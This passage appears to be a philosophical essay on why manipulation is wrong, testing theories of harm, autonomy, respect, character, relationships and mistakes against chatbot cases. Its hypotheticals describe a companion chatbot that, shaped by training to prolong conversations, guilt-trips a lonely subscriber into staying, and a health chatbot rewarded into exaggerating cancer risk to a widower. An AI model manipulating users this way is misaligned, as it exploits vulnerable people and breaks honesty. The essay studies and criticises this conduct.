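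Cohen also thinks that deception is pro tanto wrong and manipulation is not, which matters more for whether manipulation is a distinct wrong. One reason he gives is that small manipulations make social life easier. The other is that we have a negative duty not to tell people falsehoods, but a duty to make sure they reason well about what we tell them would be positive, and positive duties are weaker or don't exist.

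This argument works for the homeowner if she only failed to correct the buyers' reasoning. But Cohen himself describes manipulation as interfering with a person's judgement, which is different from failing to improve it. A firm that buries its cancellation terms under ten pages of accurate detail so that customers will misunderstand the terms is doing more than declining to help them think. The duty not to do that seems to be a negative duty, like the duty not to lie.

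## What makes exploiting people's vulnerabilities wrong

Most customers could get through ten pages of cancellation terms if they had to, but a man whose wife died last week might give up on the second page. If the firm was counting on that when it sent him the terms, it did something worse than make them hard to read. An account of why manipulation is wrong should therefore explain both why it is wrong to manipulate someone who is coping well and why it is worse to manipulate someone who isn't.

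### Kinds of vulnerability

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) observed in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* that concern for human vulnerability seems to be at the heart of bioethics, although bioethicists had little theory of what it is. In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) attribute part of the difficulty to people using the word in two ways. It can mean a condition that everyone shares, because everyone can fall ill, grieve and need other people, or a condition that only some people are in. Robert Goodin, for example, thinks that we are always vulnerable to particular agents and threats, and that some people are especially vulnerable because they are less able to protect themselves.

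In research ethics, calling a participant vulnerable signals that she may need extra protection. The label can't distinguish those participants if it applies to everyone, but if it applies only to certain groups, researchers may stereotype their members or make decisions for them without good reason.

Mackenzie and colleagues try to keep both ideas by sorting vulnerabilities by their source. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human. Their examples include hunger, lack of sleep, other people's hostility and social isolation. The need for approval also belongs here, as do the mental shortcuts that make a 90% survival rate sound better than a 10% fatality rate.

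Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. A flood may leave a well-insured family in a rich country homeless for a few months and a family in a poor country homeless for years. Grief and debt are obvious examples of circumstances that a manipulator could exploit. Adolescence is harder to classify because a sixteen-year-old's vulnerability depends on age as well as on school and friends. Mackenzie and colleagues accept that inherent and situational vulnerability overlap.

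They are especially troubled by a kind of situational vulnerability they call "pathogenic". It can come from an abusive relationship, social injustice, or help that backfires. For example, people with cognitive disabilities may need carers, and some carers abuse them. Dependence on a companion chatbot can develop in a similar way. Suppose the woman in the cancellation example subscribed because she was lonely, and found the chatbot so comforting that she stopped ringing her sister. Her remedy for loneliness has made her vulnerable to the firm, which can now change or withdraw the chatbot she relies on. Klenk describes a woman in a café confiding in an old "friend", who turns out to be a chatbot. For a while he had become oddly forgetful and shallow, but that "has since been fixed".

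Mackenzie and colleagues also distinguish dispositional (potential) vulnerability from occurrent (actual) vulnerability. Any woman who could become pregnant is dispositionally vulnerable to a dangerous birth. Whether a pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on things like her health and her distance from a hospital. Similarly, almost anyone could become lonely enough for a sad plea to work on them, but the woman using the chatbot is that lonely tonight. The chatbot has some evidence of this because she tells it how she feels.

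Even so, we shouldn't assume that a vulnerable person's choices aren't her own. Some lonely people pay for companion chatbots because they like them. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales and marketing practices that they consider manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than they are, because they seemed to take choices they thought irrational as evidence that shoppers had been manipulated.

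### Exploitation

Allen Wood's advice to leave moral judgment out of the definition of "manipulation" applies to "exploitation" as well. We can then define exploiting a vulnerability as using it to get what one wants. A tennis player who keeps hitting the ball to her opponent's weak backhand exploits a vulnerability but does nothing wrong. A lender who offers ruinous terms to a man about to lose his house also exploits a vulnerability. We still need to explain why the lender's conduct is wrong when the tennis player's is not.

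It also seems to matter who is exploiting whom. Patricia Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women in societies where women could not pursue their aims openly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that a prisoner's manipulation may be a low-key way of fighting back. A prisoner who gets an extra blanket by flattering a vain guard has exploited the guard's vanity, but few people would have much sympathy for the guard.

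### A plea and a warning

Six explanations of what makes manipulation wrong are worth testing on two cases. One is the training case, in which the woman keeps her subscription because of a sad plea that training had favoured but nobody intended.

In the other case, a widower tells a health chatbot that a mole on his back has changed shape. He has avoided doctors since his wife died in hospital. Most moles like his are harmless, but some aren't, and he ought to have it checked. The chatbot describes the deadliest kind of skin cancer at length and barely mentions how unlikely it is. He is frightened enough to make an appointment, and the doctor finds an early cancer and removes it. Nobody told the chatbot to exaggerate. It learned to because its developer rewarded it when people with worrying symptoms agreed to see a doctor, and alarming answers were the most effective at getting them to agree.

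So the same kind of process produced both messages, and both work on somebody in a bad state. They differ mainly in who benefits.

### Harm

Manipulators usually want something from their targets, and getting it usually leaves the targets worse off. If it is wrong to leave people worse off for one's own benefit, then a good deal of manipulation is wrong for that reason, from abusive relationships to unfair contracts. The same principle explains why vulnerability matters. A monthly fee does more damage to somebody in debt, and she is less likely to notice it in time.

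But the widower is better off, and something still seems to count against the way the chatbot treated him. If so, manipulation isn't wrong only because it harms its target. Suppose the chatbot could have told him the real odds, acknowledged why he hates hospitals and helped him find a small clinic, and suppose this would have got him there just as quickly. That would have been better, and harm can't explain why, since he would have ended up equally well off.

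Someone could reply that we should consider the practice and not just one lucky patient. Sunstein (2025) gives a reason to do so in *Evaluating Manipulation*. He argues that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion all displace the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake, who usually know things that outsiders don't. A chatbot that frightens everyone with a changing mole will also frighten a man whose doctor looked at his mole last week, and people who discover that the chatbot exaggerates may ignore it when it is right.

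These are good reasons for the developer to train it differently. They don't give the widower himself grounds for complaint, since his doctor hadn't looked at the mole and the warning helped him. Yet if he later learned how the chatbot had chosen its words, he could reasonably say it should have just told him the truth.

Under the harm explanation, whether the sad plea is wrong depends on what happens next. If the woman enjoys another month and barely notices the fee, there is little or nothing wrong with it. If she sees even less of her sister, there may be a good deal wrong with it, but nobody will know that for a while.

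### Autonomy

The widower's complaint sounds like a complaint about autonomy, which means, roughly, a person's ability to govern her own life. The argument is that:

1. People are entitled to make up their own minds about their own lives.
2. Manipulation interferes with how a person makes up her mind, in a way that giving her good reasons doesn't.
3. So manipulation takes from people something they are entitled to, even when it benefits them.

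One difficulty for the autonomy argument is that manipulation can support a person's autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. A defender of the argument can say that Irving interferes with her autonomy that evening but increases it overall. This would explain why he may manipulate her, and why he should prefer an honest method if it would work equally well. The widower never decided to see a doctor, so the chatbot isn't helping him keep a resolution. On the autonomy argument, manipulating him therefore needs a stronger excuse than manipulating Tonya.

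Sarah Buss makes a more serious objection. She thinks the duty not to manipulate people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She argues that manipulators typically don't take away a person's ability to choose, because they rely on her to make a choice. The woman could have cancelled, and the widower rang the clinic himself. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be a target of manipulation. She says manipulation is everywhere and is often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People falling in love tend to manage the impressions they make on each other, and it isn't obvious that they would be better off if they didn't.

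Both parts have replies. Someone with false beliefs about how to get what she wants can still choose, but she is less able to achieve the aims she has chosen for herself, and we can naturally call this a loss of autonomy. In the case of love, we can say that manipulation isn't wrong when the person would autonomously accept it. She may be happy for a suitor to be charming without agreeing to let a subscription service use her loneliness.

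The reply about love seems right, but the reply about false beliefs is too broad, because honest error can cause the same loss. The chatbot that got the pharmacy's closing time wrong left a man less able to achieve his aim, but it didn't manipulate him. So even if Buss is mistaken about what manipulation does to autonomy, the loss of autonomy can't be the only thing that distinguishes manipulation from honest error.

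The argument also doesn't require us to treat vulnerable people as less autonomous. Mackenzie and colleagues reject the idea that vulnerability and autonomy are opposites, and think help for vulnerable people should aim to restore or increase their autonomy as far as possible. By that standard, the widower's grief is a reason for the chatbot to be especially careful to let him decide rather than decide for him.

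### Treating persons as things

Manipulation may differ from honest error in the attitude behind it. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". We treat machines this way, and a familiar idea in Kant's ethics is that we mustn't treat people like that. Thomas Hill finds in Kant's discussion of respect the more specific idea that we should try to reason with others rather than use non-rational techniques on them.

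If we take this from Kant, though, we may also adopt a very intellectual picture of what a person is. Arguments would then be the only respectful way to influence people, and it would be disrespectful to comfort a friend by holding her hand, which is a standard hardly anyone could live by.

Massimo Renzo's version of the argument avoids this problem. He thinks manipulation uses people in a special way, because the manipulator relies on his target's own ability to respond to reasons. A thief who knocks you over to take your bag uses force against your body, whereas a man who tells you a sad story to get you to hand it over uses your kindness and your judgement. In Renzo's terms, the storyteller has taken over your practical agency and "turned [it] against itself". On this view, manipulation is wrong because it enlists somebody's thinking in a plan to make her think badly, not because there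 is anything wrong with emotion in itself.

Renzo's account seems to fit the plea, which works through the woman's sympathy, better than it fits the widower's case, where the chatbot's influence serves his own ends rather than somebody else's. Renzo answers that a well-meaning manipulator still imposes an end, namely that the other person should get what is good for him. But a doctor who gives a patient excellent reasons to have an operation also aims at the patient's recovery. The difference must be that she leaves him free to decide whether to pursue it, and Renzo does say the manipulator fails to treat his target as free in this way. So the imposed end alone doesn't make well-meant manipulation objectionable.

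#### Using people without having ends

This explanation has a problem when nobody intended the message. Using someone as a means requires having an end, and it is doubtful whether the companion chatbot has any. It doesn't want her money. If it has no ends, then, like a vending machine selling a drink to a thirsty man, it can't use her as a means.

We could attribute the ends to the firm, which wants revenue and gets it because she is kind. The firm didn't know it was using her kindness, but someone who stretches a net across a river is still catching fish if he is asleep when they swim into it. The firm set up a process to find whatever keeps people talking, and it collects the fees, so it seems fair to say that it uses its customers' reactions, whatever they turn out to be. Renzo's own account is stricter, since it requires manipulators to exploit their targets' agency intentionally.

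The firm can also be blamed for leaving the reply to a training process. A good employee who heard that she wanted to cancel might have wondered whether she had a reason to stay. The training process only measured what prolonged the conversation, so by relying on it the firm arranged for nobody to consider her reasons. This looks like a failure to treat her as a person, even if the chatbot is incapable of treating her in any way.

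The same is true of the widower, though less so, because his developer at least wanted him to get something he needed. But the disrespect here lies in how the firm set things up before either person typed anything. A customer who happened to get only honest replies from the chatbot would have received just as little consideration from the firm. If we think the woman who read the plea has an additional complaint, we need something else to explain it.

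### Bad character

Marcia Baron starts with the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, in which a virtue lies between too much and too little. Manipulative people go too far in influencing others, whether too often, in the wrong way, at the wrong time, with the wrong people or for the wrong ends. People at the other extreme do too little to influence others, such as those who fail to offer useful advice or who let a drunk guest drive home.

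The health chatbot should have tried to influence the widower, but not by exaggerating. If it had just told him it couldn't give medical advice and wished him a pleasant evening, it would also have treated him badly, perhaps worse.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, people can go too far in influencing others without being manipulative. Someone who coerces you does this, and so does a colleague who keeps giving you sound arguments for a decision that is none of his business after you have asked him to stop. Baron can describe what these people have in common with manipulators, but not what makes manipulators different.

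A second worry is that chatbots have no character. Their makers can argue that this excuses them, but we can also answer that firms have settled habits and that some firms are accurately described as "reckless". A firm that repeatedly rewards whatever works and never asks why it works seems to have something like Baron's vice. This is harder to say of a firm that took every precaution and still produced a chatbot that pleads.

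Someone could also judge the plea by whether a manipulative person would characteristically have sent it, even though no person did. But this makes the plea wrong because it resembles something else that is wrong, which assumes that the resemblance matters when that is what we wanted to find out.

### The terms of a relationship

People who would never assault or rob one another often manipulate their friends and relatives, as Noggle observed in *Manipulative Actions* in 1996. Manipulation among friends often feels more serious, even though it is so common. Greenspan's suggested explanation is that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Those terms vary, so a poker player expects her opponent to mislead her about his cards but has a grievance if her husband uses the same skill on her at home.

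One objection to explaining this wrong by the terms of a relationship is that strangers can manipulate each other too, as when a swindler telephones people he has never met. We can say that strangers also have a relationship, whose minimal terms forbid swindling each other, but then "the terms of a relationship" may be only another name for what people owe each other. Appealing to a relationship's terms is more informative when the relationship is special, because special relationships change what people owe each other.

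It therefore matters which relationship the woman has. She is formally the firm's customer, but she may experience the chatbot as a friend. Klenk thinks that chatbots can take on roles such as adviser and companion partly because people experience their output as coming from an agent, whatever they believe about the software. So the woman can know that she is talking to software and still rely on it to behave like a companion.

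A firm that sells companionship can't easily defend itself by saying that it never agreed to be anyone's friend. If it invites people to confide in its product as they would in a friend, it is reasonable to hold the product to some of the standards of friendship. Using a friend's loneliness to get her to pay for something falls well below those standards. Telling a friend that you will miss her is usually fine because you usually will miss her and aren't charging her for your company.

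Goodin offers another reply to the firm. He denies that our most important obligations come from agreements. Mackenzie and colleagues quote his remark that duties are often "things that just happen to you". In his view, if someone depends on you, so that your choices can hurt her, you have duties to her whether or not you chose the relationship.

This may be too strong. A man may become so attached to a singer that he is devastated when she retires, but she doesn't owe him another album. Mackenzie and colleagues find it more plausible that vulnerability is a sign of obligations with some other basis, such as harm or need, though they don't argue for this. Even on their view, the firm is harder to defend than the singer, because it encouraged the woman's dependence and profits from it each month.

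Whether the chatbot wronged the widower by frightening him about his symptoms depends on its role. If it is his adviser, it owed him a balanced account and failed to give one. His brother might insist that he go to the clinic, and perhaps frighten him too, but that would be easier to forgive, partly because his brother knows him and would stay with him at the clinic.

### The badness of mistakes

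Noggle now offers a simpler explanation. He thinks manipulation is getting people to make mistakes and that, because mistakes are bad, it is presumptively immoral, although extreme situations can justify it. The worst cases also damage people's well-being and autonomy. He returns to the theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

On this explanation, a mistake is regrettable even if it turns out well, which fits the widower's case. He makes no mistake by going to the doctor, but he is mistaken about how likely he is to have cancer, and his fear is out of proportion. The explanation also accounts for how a chatbot without aims could do something bad, since it can lead people into mistakes.

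However, people who discover they were manipulated often feel violated, and a mistake seems too minor to explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry and reports a related criticism from Shlomo Cohen, who doubts that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why wrongful manipulation is bad. If the woman keeps her subscription because she misreads the renewal date, she has made a small mistake and lost a small sum. If she keeps it because of the plea, she may lose the same amount, but she can also be angry with somebody for causing the loss.

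Noggle could answer that someone else caused the mistake in the second case. That is surely relevant, but a friend who told her the wrong renewal date would also have caused a mistake, and she would forgive him at once. If the answer is that manipulation also damages her autonomy, then autonomy explains part of the wrong that mistakes were supposed to explain.

### Manipulation without a wrong-making feature

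Each explanation fits some cases better than others. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues from this kind of result that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature is necessarily present in every case of it. His examples of such features include deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Theft, fraud and blackmail may all be wrong for somewhat different reasons. Similarly, every case of manipulation could have some feature that makes it wrong, even if no single feature is common to all of them. Cohen also needs cases with no such feature, and his examples of small manipulations that make social life easier may qualify.

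But these examples depend on what such influences do for people who live and work together, and Cohen himself says we need to understand human life before we can tell whether something like manipulation is good or bad. A plea to a departing customer probably doesn't play a comparable part in anyone's life. A chatbot that gently calmed the widower before telling him the truth might come closer to playing one.

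### Verdicts on the two cases

| Explanation | Sad plea that nobody intended | Exaggeration that gets the widower to a doctor | Whether it needs a wrongdoer with a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong only if staying leaves her worse off | No wrong to him, though perhaps a harmful practice | No |
| Autonomy | Wrong if guilt or a false belief made the choice for her | Pro tanto wrong, probably justified | No, but then it is hard to separate manipulation from honest error |
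| Treating persons as things (Mills, Renzo) | No wrong by the chatbot if it has no ends; perhaps a wrong by the firm | The same, but less serious because the developer wanted to help him | Yes |
| Bad character (Baron) | Wrong if the firm was reckless | The wrong way to influence him, but perhaps better than silence | Yes, or at least an organisation with settled habits |
| Terms of the relationship (Greenspan) | Wrong, because the firm sold her companionship | Wrong from an adviser, easier to excuse from a brother | No, but somebody must owe her something, and a firm can |
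| Badness of mistakes (Noggle) | Presumptively wrong if she stays against her better judgement or on a false belief | Presumptively wrong because of the false alarm, probably justified | No |

The explanations that need only a wronged person are easier to apply to chatbots, but they make it harder to say what the wrong is, because a person can suffer harm, make a mistake or lose some control of her life without being wronged. Klenk proposes that a person is manipulated when an injustice explains her behaviour in the right way. This also requires no wrongdoer with a mind, but we would still have to say what the injustice was. In the training case, the relational explanation gives the most convincing answer, since the firm owes the woman something and she didn't get it.

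### Why a vulnerable target makes it worse

Suppose a firm sends two customers a sad plea to stay. One is doing well, and the firm chose the other because she has just lost her mother. Both stay an extra month, pay the same fee and get the same modest enjoyment from it. Most of us would think the firm had treated the bereaved customer worse.

When two people lose the same amount but only one had a vulnerability exploited, harm can't explain the moral difference between the cases. Nor can the badness of mistakes, if both people made the same one. Harm and mistakes do help explain why vulnerable people are usually at greater risk, which matters a great deal to anyone designing a chatbot.

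Explaining the wrong as interference with autonomy gives an awkward result. If grief has already clouded the second customer's judgement, she has less autonomous choice for the firm to interfere with, so the firm might seem to have taken less from her. A defender could reply that someone who is struggling to run her own life has a stronger claim to be left in peace. That sounds right, but it relies on what we owe people who are struggling, not just on how much autonomy she loses.

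Mills and Renzo don't do much better. Grief makes one woman easier to manipulate, but the manipulator treats both women as machines. Baron can rightly say that a decent person is more careful about influencing someone who is grieving, but this doesn't explain why she is more careful.

The relational explanation works best for the case of the woman who depends on her chatbot companion. The more she relies on it, the more the firm owes her, and the worse it is for the firm to use that reliance against her. The explanation also fits manipulation that makes further manipulation easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gaslighting may do this by making a person doubt her own judgement. A plea that keeps a lonely woman talking to her chatbot, and away from her sister, can also make her easier to manipulate next time.

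The appeal to special relationships explains less well why it is wrong for a swindler to find widows by reading the death notices, since he has no such relationship with them. Unlike a tennis player's opponent, the widows never agreed to a contest in which each side would look for the other's weaknesses. A widow's grief ought to make a stranger more considerate, but the swindler sees it as a chance to make money.

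This also explains why the chatbot that frightened the widower seems less bad than the one that pleaded with the lonely woman, although he was at least as vulnerable. The developer wanted to get him to a doctor and gained nothing from his fear. If the developer had taken a fee from the clinic for each new patient, the same words would have seemed much worse, even though the cancer was found and removed.

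## Whether manipulation by a content system is a wrong of its own kind

The swindler who reads the death notices lies and takes money, so we can condemn him without treating manipulation as a separate wrong. The truthful employee who waits until the woman is loneliest is a better test, because he doesn't lie to her, coerce her or leave her worse off. On Sophie Gibert's reductive view, he may have manipulated her, but he wronged her only if he infringed one of her other rights.

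### The reductive view

According to Gibert, most philosophers think wrongful manipulation is a "basic" wrong, meaning that we can explain why it is wrong without mentioning any other wrong. They usually say it is wrong because it impairs a person's reasoning, influences it non-rationally or bypasses it. In the summary of her article in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Gibert denies that it is basic and explains the wrong by our rights against other people's interference. She adds that these are not rights to act autonomously. If a stranger chains your bicycle to a railing, he interferes with you even if you were only going to ride it on a whim.

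Her argument depends on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and yet seems to do nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several of them. A saleswoman takes a customer to the suits before the sweaters and ties, because the high price of the suits will make him willing to pay more for a sweater. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, hoping to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he will make risky, bad plays. With these cases, the argument goes roughly as follows:

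1. If manipulation is wrong because it makes people's reasoning worse, then something counts morally against every act that makes someone's reasoning worse.
2. The saleswoman, the lawyer and the basketball player all make someone's reasoning worse.
3. Nothing counts morally against what they do.
4. So manipulation isn't wrong because it makes people's reasoning worse.
5. When manipulation is wrong, it infringes some other right, such as a right not to be misled.
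6. So the infringement of that right is what makes it wrong.

The fifth premise doesn't give the last step enough support. Burglars usually damage a door or window, but that damage isn't the main reason burglary is wrong. Similarly, even if manipulation usually infringes some other right, it could still be wrong for a reason of its own, such as disrespect.

However, the cases also cause trouble for the view that manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful. Parmer points out that what the saleswoman, the lawyer and the player do is manipulation on any reasonable theory. If there is no moral objection to what they do, then any explanation that implies all manipulation is wrong must be mistaken.

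### Wrong by default

For this reason, Parmer thinks the important issue is whether manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that an act can be wrong simply because it is manipulation, unless it has a special justification. This is different from asking whether the wrong is basic. If manipulating people always means failing to respect them as equals, then manipulation is wrong by default, but the wrong isn't basic, because we can't explain that kind of respect without moral terms. The wrong could also be basic without manipulation being wrong by default, as it would be if manipulation were wrong only when it caused more pain than pleasure.

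A special justification may outweigh a person's claim, in which case he may still be owed an apology, or it may remove the claim. In one of Gibert's cases, a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, and Gibert takes this as a sign that manipulating him wasn't wrong even by default. Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for arresting him either, although locking people up is plainly wrong by default. By taking hostages, he forfeited his claim not to be locked up, and he may also have forfeited his claim not to be manipulated.

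That seems a good answer, but it doesn't cover a basketball player who falls for a taunt, since he hasn't taken anyone hostage. The first of Parmer's two replies to such cases is that many people do object to manipulation in sport, negotiation and court. American football referees can penalise unsportsmanlike conduct, rugby players can receive a penalty for faking an injury, and American judges can exclude relevant evidence they think is likely to mislead the jury. Some writers on negotiation object even to doing someone a small favour so that he will feel indebted when the serious bargaining starts.

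These examples weaken Gibert's third premise but don't refute it. Sports have rules against many things that aren't immoral, such as stepping over a line, and people can criticise a taunt as unpleasant without thinking that the player who fell for it was wronged.

In his other, stronger reply, Parmer grants that these tactics are permissible and says conventions make them so. Knocking people out is wrong by default, but boxers may do it to each other because they have agreed to box. People who enter a game or a negotiation give up their claim not to be manipulated there, and the convention serves a purpose, such as the pleasure of the game.

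Gibert objects that the conventions would have to be oddly selective. In a negotiation, it may be permissible to play on a man's ego, but not to bring up a shameful episode from his past so that he can't think clearly. She argues that if he had given up his claim against having his reasoning made worse, both tactics should be permissible. Parmer answers that the man has given up only the complaint that the other side is manipulating him, and can still complain that they have invaded his privacy. In the same way, if you invite someone into your house and he breaks down the door, you can complain about the damage but not about trespass.

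This answer works when there is a second right to appeal to. It is less clear what Parmer should say about a negotiator who spends three days making her counterpart doubt his own memory. She may have told him no outright lies and revealed no secrets, but she seems to have gone beyond anything he agreed to. Perhaps the conventions of negotiation permit flattery and forbid this. Parmer accepts that somebody still has to work out in detail what people give up when they compete.

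His reply to Gibert also matters for chatbots. A customer haggling over a car knows she is haggling, so the saleswoman may be able to say that the customer accepted the usual tactics. A woman talking to her companion chatbot at bedtime isn't playing a game or negotiating, so even if conventions excuse the basketball player, they don't obviously excuse the chatbot's plea.

### Complaints that don't mention a right

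Parmer also argues that the reductive view makes a very common complaint mistaken. People say "you manipulated me" as if that were enough to show they were wronged. If Gibert is right, they are always complaining either about something else or about nothing, and she needs to explain why so many people make this mistake.

Parmer develops his objection with one of Gibert's cases. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly has violated Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference we have.

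Gibert can reply that people accept a right not to be misled in many cases that don't involve manipulation, such as food labels. She can also reply that "you manipulated me" may be like "you cheated me", which someone can say correctly before working out exactly how she was cheated.

Janice, whose father made her feel so guilty that she gave up her trip to Brazil, is a harder case for the reductive view than Tom. Her father may really be terrified. He hasn't stopped her from going, and parents are entitled to express their worries. It is hard to name a right he has infringed, other than a right not to have people use guilt to influence her, which is very close to a right against manipulation. Her case therefore makes it hard for the reductive view to pass both of the tests that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets for it: all clearly wrongful manipulation must violate some right,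 and we need independent reason to believe in the rights involved.

Massimo Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and his own theory can explain Janice's complaint without appealing to a further right. Her complaint is that her father used her concern for her parents to make her act against her own reasons. But the basketball player uses her opponent's pride in much the same way, so Renzo needs to explain why that is acceptable, and he could use Parmer's conventions to do so.

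Even if Renzo is right, manipulation may be less distinct than it appears. Sunstein thinks that, on Kantian grounds, manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons: they deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. On that view, manipulation is a separate way of wronging people, but what makes it wrong isn't unique to it. This claim is more modest than the one Gibert attacks, and is enough to explain why the employee can wrong the woman without lying to her.

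### An ordinary morning

Shlomo Cohen would question whether we should start from a presumption against manipulation. He thinks manipulation seems bad because we think of the most extreme examples, so he describes the small manipulations of an ordinary morning. You wake to an alarm clock you set ten minutes fast. You brush your teeth with toothpaste that contains a white substance added only to suggest cleanliness. Your small daughter won't take off her pyjamas, so you tell her that if she can dress faster than you, she is really a grown-up. You text a colleague to say you'll be late, and you exaggerate the reason because she is easily offended. On the stairs you give your grumpy landlord a big smile because it helps to stay on good terms with him.

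Cohen counts all of this as manipulation, and says there may be no other behaviour that people find so suspect yet practise so constantly. If he is right, calling something manipulation is hardly a criticism.

These examples, however, are less alike than they look. You set the alarm clock yourself and know that it is fast. The daughter is a child in her parent's care. The landlord probably wouldn't mind learning why you smiled, but the colleague might well mind learning that you had invented part of your excuse. That suggests the invention was a small wrong, which most people would forgive. A presumption against manipulation can allow for wrongs this small.

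Even if Cohen is right about how we should use the word, that would probably make little difference to the cancellation example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we define manipulation neutrally, we still have to explain why some of it is wrong. We would then ask whether the employee's message is more like the smile on the stairs or the guilt trip over Brazil. He picked the hour because she would find it hardest to refuse then, so it is more like the guilt trip.

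### A right to mental integrity

In the three chatbot cases, Gibert can argue that the plea infringes the woman's right not to be misled, if it gives her a false idea of the chatbot's feelings. The employee's case is harder, since he is telling the truth. Gibert might say that he infringes the woman's privacy by misusing what she confided about her evenings. But if he knew nothing about her and only guessed that subscribers are loneliest on Christmas night, he would be neither lying nor breaking a confidence.

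One remaining candidate is a right over one's own mind. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, describe such a right as protecting people against significant nonconsensual interference with their minds. They compare it with the right to bodily integrity, which many states already recognise. Some people argue by analogy that if we accept a right against unwanted interference with our bodies, it would be inconsistent to deny one for our minds.

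Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, argues that we have a moral right against having our mental states significantly altered by a process that is insensitive to the reasons for or against the alteration. For example, if somebody could make you fond of a politician by shining a light at you, the light would change your attitude whether or not the politician deserved it. Douglas defends the right partly by appealing to cases and partly by appealing to self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves.

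The right looks useful to Gibert because the arguments for it don't start from manipulation. But it may not cover the plea, since a pang of guilt on one evening may not be a significant alteration. It also isn't clear that the process is insensitive to reasons. The woman feels guilty because she believes that someone will be sad, and if she learned that he had been joking, her guilt would probably disappear. By contrast, a chatbot that spent six months making her anxious whenever she was away from it would alter her mind significantly, and the anxiety might persist after she stopped believing she had any reason for it.

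If we lowered the threshold so that a single plea counted as significant, the right would also protect the basketball player's opponent from taunts and the customer from the saleswoman's route through the shop. Gibert says nobody wrongs them. She could reply that they consented to the influence, but she rejects this kind of reply when Parmer's side makes it. If we raise the threshold so that the taunts are too trivial to matter, the plea may be too trivial as well.

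Gibert faces a further problem even if the threshold can be set in the right place. Her opponents said that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to reasoning, and a right against changes to the mind that ignore reasons is close to that view. She could still claim that manipulation is wrong only because it infringes a right, but that right would include most of the view she set out to replace.

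### Whether a machine makes a different kind of wrong

Suppose the employee wrongs the woman. The chatbot's message might wrong her in the same way, the only difference being that such messages are cheaper to produce and sent more often. Or it might be wrong in a way that no message from a person could be.

Tarsney argues that AI should be held to stricter standards than people. We tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident that they will find her client innocent, and a car manufacturer advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a better one. Tarsney thinks we can live with this partly because we expect it, so we discount what the lawyer and the manufacturer say. He also thinks human beings are roughly equal in intelligence and communication skill, which limits how far one person can take advantage of another by subtle means.

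Neither may hold for AI systems. They can write individual messages to millions of people at once and answer their replies. They can pose as many people on social media, giving a false impression of public opinion. Future systems may be so persuasive that they can mislead us badly without saying anything we would object to in a person. We may also come to trust them without thinking. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on his navigation app that it could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He doubts that competition will keep such influence in check, because one political party could gain an advantage just by getting the newest system a few months before its opponents.

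Higher standards may also be easier to apply to machines. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, which Tarsney quotes, suggests that AI systems could meet them more consistently than people do and would cost less to monitor, and that protecting a machine's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's.

These are reasons for stricter rules, but they don't imply a different kind of wrong. Lorries often have lower speed limits than cars because they do more damage when they crash, but a speeding lorry driver commits the same kind of wrong as a speeding motorist. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls AI's power to persuade "hypersuasion", which may suggest a new kind of persuasion, but the word can also describe a large amount of the familiar kind.

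Three features of chatbots seem to offer better support for a difference in kind. The firm may know far more about the woman than she knows about it. The chatbot can tailor what it writes to her. And she can be hurt but the chatbot can't, whereas an employee who tells her that he'll be sad could be hurt by a cold reply.

All three have human precedents. A family doctor knows much more about a patient's body than the patient does, a confidence trickster fits his story to his victim, and some people can end a friendship without feeling anything. The combination may be new. A television advertisement reaches millions but shows them all the same message, so journalists and rivals can see it and criticise it. A confidence trickster adapts to each victim but has time for only a few. A chatbot can reach as many people as the advertisement with messages as personal as the trickster's, and nobody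 else need see them. This removes the protection that public scrutiny gave people against mass persuasion. That is a strong reason to worry more about chatbots, but it doesn't give their victims a complaint that a trickster's victim couldn't make.

One objection to stricter standards for AI is that we should judge the same act alike whoever does it. This has some force. If two charities sent out the same appeal, word for word, and a volunteer wrote one while a chatbot wrote the other, it would be strange to condemn only the second charity. Tarsney can answer that he is worried about the volume and quality of AI-generated content. But a small charity may send only fifty letters, so a rule based on volume should apply to whoever sends millions of messages, not to everyone who uses a model to write one.

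The objection is weaker when the standard depends on a role. If a firm that sells companionship owes its customers more than an advertiser does, we can hold its chatbot to a higher standard than an advertisement. This would not treat machines and people differently, because a human companion who charged a monthly fee would have to meet the same standard.

If manipulation by a content system is a different kind of wrong, it could be a lesser one. Part of what is wrong with a guilt trip may be the contempt or coldness of the person behind it, and a message that nobody composed may lack that part. The woman might be less hurt to learn that the words came from a training process than to learn that a man had waited until she was loneliest to send them.

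### One choice in 200

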